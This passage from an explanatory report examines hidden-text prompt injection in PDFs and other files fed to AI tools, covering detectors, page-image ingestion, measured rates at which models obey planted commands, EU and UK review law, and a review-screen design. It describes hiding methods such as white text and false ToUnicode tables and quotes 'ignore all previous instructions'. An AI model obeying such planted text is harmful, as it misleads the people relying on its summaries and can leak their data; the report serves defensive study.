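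The planted text in CrackedPDFs consists of instructions, so the results do not show whether the detector would catch a false renewal clause. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not list false ToUnicode tables among the hiding methods. They also did not test the detector on scans or real business documents, or against attackers who adjust a file until the detector passes it.

### Comparing the page with the text

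Murray's PhantomLint compares what the file stores with what the page shows:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and records where each block is on the page.
2. It compares each block with a list of ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as "give a positive review". A language model matches the meaning as well as the exact words. Blocks without a match go no further.
3. For each suspicious block, it draws the smallest area of the page that contains the block and runs OCR on that image.
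4. It lists the words in the block that OCR did not find.
5. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

The small area in step 3 matters because the same phrase may appear visibly elsewhere on the page. PhantomLint only checks whether the words appear in the image, so it does not need a rule for each hiding method.

| Test set | Documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
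| Synthetic files covering nine kinds of hiding | 26 | Found all 26 |
| Real documents with a hidden prompt | 113 | Found all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible prompt | 6 | Flagged none |
| Papers accepted by ICML in 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms (0.092%) |

PhantomLint found all 113 real cases, but that is weak evidence that it would catch hidden instructions with unusual wording. Most of the documents came from Murray's web searches for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on PhantomLint's list.

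OCR errors caused all three false alarms. Two involved letters from outside the English alphabet, and the third involved text the authors had deliberately set in very small type. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.27%.

Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found no real ones. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

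PhantomLint's low false-alarm rate depends on step 2, which excludes most of the document from the comparison. To catch a false renewal clause, the tool would have to skip that step and compare every block, so an OCR error anywhere in the contract could cause a false alarm.

It would also need a different comparison. PhantomLint looks for extracted words that are missing from the page, but not for words on the page that are missing from the extracted text, so it would not detect a lost exit fee. It does not check word order, so it would pass the scrambled price schedule. It also ignores numbers when identifying hidden text, so it could miss a notice period that changed from 180 days to 30.

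The check is also slow. It averaged 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set, even though it ran OCR only on suspicious blocks.

PhantomLint reads PDFs with MuPDF, and parsers differ, so it could also miss text that the AI tool receives. The AI service is best placed to run the check because it can compare the page with the exact text it will give the model.

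Liu and Ming propose dual-view checking as a longer-term defence. They argue that a service must decide which differences between the two views are legitimate and block the others until someone checks them. To do this, the service must show that person the differences in a form they can use.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a company screens 10,000 files and 1% of them are altered, which is roughly the rate of deliberately hidden text in hireEZ's résumés. At the combined detector's rates from CrackedPDFs:

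- Of the 100 altered files, it flags 100 × 971/973, or about 100.
- Of the 9,900 clean files, it flags 9,900 × 78/1,946, or about 397.
- The share of alarms that are right is 100 ÷ (100 + 397), or about 20%.

Only one alarm in five is correct. In the CrackedPDFs test, 93% of alarms were correct because a third of the files were altered. If only 0.1% of the company's files were altered, about 2% of alarms would be correct.

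An alarm would still be useful, because a file that triggers one has a 20% chance of being altered, up from 1% before the scan. Looking at the page alone cannot reveal this difference. Among the roughly 9,500 files that don't trigger an alarm, the expected number of altered ones is 0.2.

The same calculation for the other two detectors gives very different results:

| Detector | Altered files flagged, out of 100 | Clean files flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
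|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, extracted text only | 25 | About 200 | About 11% |
| Combined detector from CrackedPDFs | 100 | 397 | 20% |
| PhantomLint | 100 | 9 | 92% |

This comparison is not a fair ranking, because PhantomLint's rates come from different documents and mostly from prompts with familiar wording. The combined detector's detection and false-alarm rates both come from artificial one-page files, so its 20% is only illustrative and doesn't predict results on real documents.

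The false-alarm rate can be very different on real files. The rules-based detector in the hireEZ study wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of clean résumés, but résumés are fairly uniform, and the detector used a language model to dismiss accidental cases.

A company can measure a detector's false alarm rate by running it on a few hundred of its own trusted files. In 500 files, a 4% rate would produce about 20 false alarms and a 0.2% rate about one. The detection rate is harder to measure. The company could hide harmless test text in copies of its documents, but a supplier might use a method the company hadn't tested. A supplier with access to the same detector could also adjust the contract until it passed.

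### Giving the model only the displayed page

Render-based ingestion does not have to decide what is suspicious:

1. The service draws each page as an image.
2. It discards the text stored in the file.
3. It either runs OCR and gives the model the result, or gives the image to a model that can read it.

Converting the document to images before the AI reads it removes white and transparent text, text off the page, switched-off layers, metadata, attachments and zero-width characters. It also handles mismatches between stored and displayed content that involve no invisible text. Even with a false ToUnicode table, the image of page 41 shows the real renewal clause. An image of a spreadsheet shows the $1,000 the reader sees, even if the cell stores 1,000,000.

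Liu and Ming call using page images instead of extracted text the strongest defence against false text in a PDF's text layer, provided that a service does so consistently. Luo and colleagues also favour it for documents where security matters. Gemini's web chat seemed inconsistent, using page images for short files but not for a 120-page one. Sending the model both page images and extracted text does not provide this defence, because the false text still reaches the model.

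**Cost.** The extra cost is greatest for long documents, which people are also least likely to read in full.

Render-based ingestion doesn't harm people who use screen readers if the service makes temporary images for the model and leaves the original file alone. But if a company replaces its files with page images, these readers lose the text, headings and picture descriptions. OCR can restore the words but not the author's description of a chart.

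Even with temporary images, the model does not receive those descriptions or other invisible material that may be useful, such as bookmarks, speaker notes and the data file attached to an electronic invoice. A service could let users add this material, labeled as not coming from the displayed page.

A blind user could also get two different renewal clauses from a split-view contract. Their screen reader might read out the false one from the stored text, while the AI tool reported the real one from the image.

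**Reading errors.** OCR can misread a digit in a price or an account number, an error that stored text usually avoids. Models that read images directly can also lose accuracy. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six small or low-cost models the same 191 documents as text and as page images. On ordinary questions, the models' image scores were 93% to 102% of their text scores.

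Results varied more when an answer required two separate passages. With images, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, reached only 62% of its text score, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano reached 89%, and the other four models reached between 97% and 103%. Questions about the supplier contract could easily require two passages, for example if an annex amended the renewal clause on page 41. A company should therefore test a model on such questions before switching to page images.

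### Commands that are visible on the page

Rendering the page as an image does not remove a command printed on it. An officer skimming 60 pages might miss a command in a footnote, so it matters whether the model would follow it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also put visible commands in their documents. One was to add a marker after the answer, and another was to replace the whole answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often each model followed them.

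| Model | Add a marker: text | Add a marker: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |

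Every model followed commands less often when they were in an image, but the benefit varied by model and command. Larger type and sharper images, which an attacker or a service could introduce, each made Qwen more than 25 percentage points more likely to replace its answer. When the researchers allowed up to eight versions of a command, most of the benefit disappeared for Qwen, and for Gemini on two of the three kinds of command they tested. GPT-5-nano remained much safer with images.

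The models had often read the commands they did not follow. Gemini could copy out more than 90% of the commands to add a marker but obeyed far fewer.

Services have a reason to choose carefully between OCR and direct image reading. Liu, Xu and colleagues ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the resulting text. Across 89 documents, Qwen followed 41.8% of the commands in the OCR text, compared with 1.1% in the images and 71.0% in the original text. Both methods read the rendered page, so both would have removed hidden text, but OCR turned visible commands back into text, which Qwen followed more often than commands in images.

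### Drawing text that software has already extracted

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called Pictionary. Unlike render-based ingestion, Pictionary starts with text that software has already extracted, then draws it as an image for the model. If the extracted text contains the false renewal clause, Pictionary draws that clause in clear black type. It is meant to make models less likely to obey commands and does not remove hidden content.

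It did this for nearly all of the ten models in the study. In one of the two benchmarks, the share of successful attacks fell from 75% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3. The researchers also tested stronger attacks, including automated searches for better commands and 144 hours of work by seven human experts. Against the strongest attacks in the same benchmark, the success rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 100% to 17.8%.

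The drop in performance varied with the task. Three models lost at most 2.1 percentage points on customer-service tasks. On a programming benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini lost 9 to 10 points, while Kimi K2.6 lost none.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues suggest that the Pictionary defence works because developers train models to follow instructions mainly in text. When the researchers trained a model on harmless instructions in images, the benefit shrank. Future models could therefore lose the protection as they get better at following instructions in images. The researchers also state that Pictionary does not protect against attacks that arrive as images.

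### Text that machine vision can read and people overlook

Render-based ingestion gives the model and the reviewer the same page, but they may not detect the same things on it. For example, OCR can pick up Murray's near-white text on a page that looks blank to a person.

AI browsers, which can act on web pages for their users, have the same weakness. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, security staff at Brave, describes instructions in screenshots that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet could read but people would not notice. According to Auth0, a company that makes login software, the Brave team used faint light-blue text on a yellow background. Brave has a commercial interest in such findings because it makes a competing browser, but the weakness is consistent with Murray's result.

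*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that with this method, text that blends further into the background is harder for people to notice but also harder for a model to read and follow. A false ToUnicode table involves no such trade-off, because it doesn't change how the page looks. Render-based ingestion therefore leaves attackers with fewer and less reliable methods.

A service can narrow it further by blurring faint text before the software reads it, as Murray did. Choosing how much to blur takes judgement, because too much would also remove pale small print that a careful reader could make out. Reviewers with different eyesight or screens might also disagree about which text is visible.

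### Testing a vendor's claim of immunity

Thomson Reuters claims in *When a filing says one thing to the judge* that hidden instructions cannot reach CoCounsel, its AI tool for lawyers. The company says CoCounsel runs OCR on imported Word and PDF files, and that OCR captures "only text that is visible to the human eye".

If CoCounsel works as described, it should keep out white text like Matthew Elliott's. But the company published no test results with the claim, and Murray's finding contradicts the company's general statement about OCR. The claim also covers "extremely small fonts", but OCR's ability to read tiny type depends on how sharply the service renders the page. People outside the company can't settle these points from the description alone.

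A buyer could test the claim with harmless files that each contain a unique false answer, as Liu and Ming did. The set should include these cases:

- white, nearly white and tiny text
- a false ToUnicode table
- the same kinds of hidden text in every file format the company uses
- the same text on the last page of a very long document

If the tool returns a planted false answer, the claim is wrong for that kind of file. If it doesn't, the model may still have received the text and left it out of its response, so the buyer should also ask the tool directly for the planted answer and repeat each test several times. The buyer would also need to repeat the tests after updates, since a vendor can change how a product reads files without changing its name.

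## What would a human reviewer need to see for the review to work?

Testing an AI tool with planted text can prove that some hidden content gets through, but not that none ever will. Organisations therefore also rely on a person to check the tool's work, and some laws push them to do so. In the contract example, the manager does this check and can open the displayed contract and the summary, but not the text the model summarised.

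### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The law firm alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, from White & Case, lists employment, education and the administration of justice among the areas these requirements cover. A tool that screens résumés could therefore be high-risk, while one that summarises a manufacturer's supplier contracts probably isn't.

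The EU postponed these requirements shortly before they were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

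The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rule on human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

All of these concern the system or its output, and none mentions the input. The wording doesn't settle whether the reviewer must see the extracted text. It could reasonably be read to require this, because a reviewer can't notice an anomaly in text they can't see. The article also requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which could include a display of the extracted text. But a vendor could supply a clear explanation of each score and an override button without ever showing the reviewer what the model had read.

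The security rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page is more relevant to the problem. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, with defences that cover, where appropriate, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A résumé with hidden skills fits the first description well but the second less well, because a model that reports a hidden skill has read its input correctly. In either case, the rule sets requirements for the system and doesn't give the reviewer anything more to look at.

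Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person, but token involvement is not enough. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes the standard from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider "all the relevant data". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that meaningful human intervention also matters under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for the police.

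This standard would protect a job applicant but not a manufacturer buying from a supplier. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR. White & Case reported that these changes were not yet law when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

According to the AEPD, reviewers must be able to know everything that shaped the decision, including the input data and how the organisation collected it. They also need software that lets them analyse the information in the format the system used, or convert it to one they can read. A résumé screener often works from extracted text. The AEPD doesn't mention hidden content, and its post explains the law rather than adding to it. But an organisation that followed this advice would have to show reviewers the text the model received.

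Human review at the end of the process may also come too late. The AEPD cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court treated calculating a score as itself an automated decision, because another organisation relied on the score decisively. If a vendor's score determines which applicants get an interview, the organisation may need a meaningful check on how the software produced it, including the text the software read.

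British law is now separate, and the regulator there, the ICO, has looked at how employers use recruitment tools. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought the tools only supported decisions. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of low-scoring candidates, which amounts to letting the software reject them.

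In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter reviews every score, profile and response and can also consult the CVs. That recruiter could still miss skills an applicant listed in hidden text, since the displayed CV doesn't show them. Accidental errors could do more harm. If software scrambled an honest applicant's two-column CV and gave it a low score, a manager who only glanced at low scorers would never open the CV to see what the applicant had written.

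### What security and legal advisers recommend

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. It notes that injected text can affect a model even if people cannot see it. It also recommends human approval for high-risk actions, but a person could approve an action, such as sending an email, without seeing the text that prompted it.

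Employment lawyers gave similar advice in 2026. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard" against manipulated hiring tools. The law firm also recognizes that most hidden text in résumés is false or copied information rather than commands. It separately advises employers to adopt tools that flag invisible text, and notes that some applicant-tracking systems strip formatting, which can expose hidden text to reviewers.

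Mintz's ranking is hard to accept as it stands. A recruiter who reads only the displayed résumé cannot find hidden skills, however carefully they read. Human review becomes an important safeguard against manipulation only once the employer has also followed the advice to expose hidden text.

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* recommends logging what the system reviewed, generated and did. It also tells employers to watch for odd output, such as strangely enthusiastic recommendations. Logging helps with any kind of hidden content if the log includes the extracted text, but watching for odd output helps much less when the hidden content is a false but plausible clause.

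| Source | What the reviewer should be able to see or do | Does it address hidden input? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, interpret its output and override it | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Nothing, because the duty falls on the system | Manipulated inputs in general |
| EU data protection guidelines | Consider all relevant data and change the decision | No |
| AEPD | Examine the input data in the system's format or a readable conversion | Not by name, but the advice would cover it |
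| ICO | Weigh scores, responses and other factors for every candidate | No |
| OWASP | Approve high-risk actions | Yes, as a risk |
| Mintz | Review decisions, with tools that flag invisible text | Yes |
| Ohio Employer Law Blog | Check logs of what the system reviewed | Yes |

### A side-by-side review screen

Courts, Schlegel writes, run on trust that "the record a judge reads is the record the system processes". A review tool could replace that trust with a check. It would need to do seven things:

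1. Keep the original file unchanged, with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.
2. Save an image of every page, and show the reviewer that image.
3. Save the exact text the model received, and show it beside the page.
4. Compare the two, and highlight words that are extra, missing, different or in another order.
5. Link each claim in the AI's answer to a place on the page image.
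6. Record the parser, its version and settings, and whether the model received text, images or both.
7. Hold the answer until someone has dealt with the differences, and record what they decided.

The saved images matter because programs can also display the same page differently, and an image lets everyone discuss the same view of it. In 82 of Liu and Ming's groups of test files, different programs extracted the same text but drew visibly different pages. If the purchasing officer and the manager used different viewers, the contract might look different to each of them.

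The text in step 3 must be the text that reached the model. This may be less than the parser extracted, because a retrieval system passes on only some of it. The screen should show the full extracted text and mark the passages the model received for this question, so the manager can see whether the renewal clause was among them.

Step 4 has to take account of order. A comparison that ignored position would pass the scrambled price schedule.

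The links in step 5 must lead to the page image. If they led to the extracted text, a reviewer checking the false renewal clause would find it there, and it would appear to be supported. When the tool cannot find a claim on any page, it should mark the claim as unsupported.

Each approval covers only the parser version recorded in step 6, because the next version may extract different text from the same file. Liu and Ming warn that fixing individual extractors is not a lasting solution, because new software can follow the PDF standard and still reopen the same gaps. After an update, the tool could extract the text again and flag the file for another review only if the text had changed.

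Some material that the page does not display, such as a chart's description or a presentation's speaker notes, belongs in the model's input. The tool could put this material in a third panel, labelled as absent from the page. It should also show the differences in a plain list with both wordings, so that a blind reviewer can check them with a screen reader.

Liu and Ming call for a "boundary contract" between the page and the text, but they do not test a review screen. The controlled experiments on reviewers described earlier did not include one either, so how well people would use one is unknown.

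### The supplier contract on the review screen

Suppose the purchasing officer uploads the 60-page contract to a tool built this way. Before the model writes anything, the screen lists five differences.

| Place | Displayed page | Text for the model | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page | Page number in the footer | Page number in the middle of a sentence | Accepts it once for the whole file |
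| Page 3 | "é" in the supplier's name | An apostrophe and a plain "e" | Accepts it |
| Page 22 | Support costs 9,000 | 9,000 is no longer beside "support" | Corrects the table |
| Page 41 | The contract renews unless the buyer gives 180 days' notice | The contract ends unless both parties renew it in writing | Stops the review |
| Page 44 | Leaving early costs 40% of the remaining fees | No such clause | Stops the review |

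With the two versions of the renewal clause side by side, anyone who can read a contract can see that they conflict, so the officer does not need to know what a ToUnicode table is. The officer also learns about the missing exit fee, which nobody could have found by checking the summary's claims one at a time.

Someone may have altered the file deliberately, so the officer should not just correct these two clauses and carry on. The officer should keep the original, the saved text and the parser record, then ask the supplier how the differences arose. For suspected injections, Ohio Employer Law Blog similarly advises stopping the affected workflow and preserving the evidence before calling in security and legal staff. If the supplier sends a new copy, the tool should run the whole comparison again.

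Suppose instead that the officer wrongly accepts the difference on page 41. The manager can still catch the error. In the summary, a link beside the claim that the contract ends unless both parties renew it opens the image of page 41. The manager reads the clause there and sees the conflict in a minute or two, without searching 60 pages.

The screen is weaker when the extracted text is correct but the model leaves something out. If the exit fee reached the model but the summary didn't mention it, there would be no difference to highlight and no claim to click. The tool could help a little by marking the pages that no claim cites. With 12 claims, the manager would see at least 48 uncited pages and could check them for terms on a prepared list. That would still take time, but it would direct the manager to the right part of the contract.

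### What people see when they sign

People who design digital signatures have faced a version of this problem for years. A signature program uses a secret key to calculate a code from the contents of a file, and anyone can later check that the signed contents haven't changed. But the signer looks at a page that viewing software has drawn from those contents, rather than at the contents themselves.

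Security engineers use the principle "what you see is what you sign". EU law applies part of it to qualified electronic signatures, which have the same legal effect as handwritten ones. A signing device must not alter the data or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing.

In 2021, Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann showed in *Shadow Attacks* that someone could sign a PDF without seeing all of its content. The attacker prepares a file with hidden content, and the signer sees only a harmless page. After the signing, the attacker makes a type of change that the PDF format permits, and the viewer displays the hidden content instead. Vulnerable viewers still showed the signature as valid.

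A shadow attack changes the displayed page after a person has approved it. The supplier contract never changes; its displayed page and extracted text conflict from the start. Liu and Ming therefore treat the two as separate problems. In both cases, however, a person judges the page, and the approval then covers the whole file, including content the page doesn't show.

A valid signature on the supplier's contract would therefore show that nobody had changed the signed contents since the supplier signed them, but it would not reassure the officer about the extracted text. If the signed contents included a false ToUnicode table, the signature would cover it too.

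The precedent also suggests how to record an approval. When the manager approves the contract, the tool could calculate one hash from the original file, the page images, the text the model received and the parser record. If the company later had to explain why it missed the notice date, it could establish what the manager saw and what the model read. A record of the approval alone would not show that the two differed.

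### The cost of checking every difference

Most differences are harmless, so the main drawback is the time the reviewer spends checking them. Suppose the contract has 500 words on each page, or 30,000 in total, and the reviewer needs 20 seconds for each difference. The rates below are only examples.

| Words with a harmless difference | Differences in the contract | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
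| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

Reading the whole contract at three minutes a page would take three hours. If 1 word in 100 differs, the check would take more than half that time, and few reviewers would do it properly.

Grouping repeated differences reduces the reviewer's work. If 280 of the 300 differences are the same broken accent, the reviewer can accept them with one decision and check the other 20 in about seven minutes. The grouping must be narrow, though. Accepting one particular broken accent is fairly safe, but a rule that ignores all missing footers would hide the loss of the pressure limit in Li's pump manual.

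Even ten minutes a file can lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people see so many harmless warnings that they start to dismiss them all. If 1% of contracts are altered and each contract has 30 harmless differences, the reviewer would check about 3,000 of them for every altered contract. The company could add a few harmless test alterations to see how often reviewers still notice them, then remove the alterations before anyone uses the file.

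Sorting the differences would also help. The tool could list changed numbers, dates, names and words such as "not" first, then whole sentences that appear in only one version, and broken accents last. The reviewer would then see the false renewal clause early, while still paying attention.

For long files, the software could compare every page at upload but show most differences only when an answer used the affected passage. Nobody would then have to check the renewal clause to answer a question about delivery dates. The company would also not have to guess at upload which differences will matter.

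A warning that appears when a passage is retrieved does not work for missing text. If the parser dropped the exit fee, no retrieved passage could contain it, so the warning would never appear. Someone would have to check the missing passages at upload, even if the other differences could wait until retrieval.

No design helps if the reviewer has no time to use it. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute over an eight-hour day. An organisation with that workload would have to hire more reviewers or let software make fewer of the decisions that need review.

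Saving a copy of everything the model received also creates a risk, because the copy may include personal data, trade secrets or deleted wording that the sender never meant to share. The company needs to decide who may open these copies and when to delete them.

### When the AI service does not show its text

The review screen depends on access to the model's input, which commercial services do not ordinarily display. Asking the chatbot to repeat the document is a poor substitute, because it may shorten or tidy the text, and the reviewer cannot tell what it changed. A company has four better options:

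| Option | What it achieves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Extract and check the text first, then send only that text | The company knows what document text it supplied | The model loses the layout and pictures |
| Send only images of the pages | The original hidden text never leaves the company | The service may run OCR and make errors the reviewer cannot see |
| Require the vendor to supply the extracted text | The reviewer can compare it with the page | The company has to trust that the vendor's copy is complete |
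| Test the service with planted text | The company learns how the service behaved on those files | The service may treat longer files or later versions differently |

The first option gives the most control, and a company that builds its own tools can already use it. The officer would check the extracted text against the page, correct page 41, and send the model the corrected text instead of the PDF, bypassing the service's own PDF parser.

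A company that buys a finished product may only be able to negotiate with the vendor. Mintz advises employers to ask vendors how they detect hidden text and defend against injections. It would also help to ask more specifically whether a reviewer can see the text used for each answer, which file types and lengths change the processing method, and how the vendor announces a new parser. A displayed list of processing steps may be incomplete, as Liu and Ming found with Kimi's web chat.

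If the vendor refuses to supply the text, the company can still use the tool for low-risk work, such as finding the page that contains a clause. The officer would then read the clause on the displayed page. But if a decision depends on the tool's answer, nobody at the company could complete the comparison without that text.

### Limiting what the AI tool can do

Reviewers will sometimes miss a hidden command or not see the output before it takes effect. Mintz and the Ohio Employer Law Blog advise employers to give an AI tool only the access it needs. Mintz also advises requiring confirmation before any sensitive action.

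The benefit depends on what the supplier has hidden in the contract.

| What the tool can do | Possible effect of a hidden command | Possible effect of a false renewal clause |
|---|---|---|
| Read this contract and answer | A distorted answer | A wrong summary |
| Search the company's other files | Confidential material in the answer | A wrong summary |
| Send email | Confidential material sent to an outsider | An email with the wrong terms |
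| Approve contracts | Approval that nobody gave | Approval based on the wrong terms |

In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer drew on an outsider's email and internal material, and led to contact with an outside server. Blocking any one of these three would have stopped the leak. A company can apply similar restrictions by processing documents from outsiders in a separate session that cannot open internal files or contact other servers. A hidden command could still distort the answer, but it could not expose anything outside that session.

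A confirmation step protects against actions that the person can recognise as wrong. If the tool is about to send the company's pricing file to an unknown address, the manager can refuse. The screen should show the recipient, the data and the document that led to the action, because a vague question such as "Continue?" would give the manager no reason to hesitate.

None of this protects against a wrong summary. A tool restricted to reading one contract can still report the false renewal clause, and a manager who is authorized to approve the contract can then do so. The harm may also come from inaction. If the company believes the contract ends by itself, it will not send the notice 180 days before the end date, and the contract will renew for three years. In that case, there is no action for the tool to ask about or for a permission rule to block.

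Scores create a similar problem, even when an employer lets its AI tool sort applicants but not reject them. In the ICO's case study, the tool could only mark candidates red, amber or green, but the manager rejected the red ones after a glance. The limit on the tool changed little because the manager treated its score as the decision.

For these cases, the organisation has to limit how its staff use the output. It could forbid rejections based on a score alone, or require a reviewer to record a reason from the displayed résumé. For the supplier contract, the manufacturer could require the manager to copy the renewal date, notice period and exit fee from the displayed pages into the approval form. Those terms would then be right even if the tool had read a different contract.
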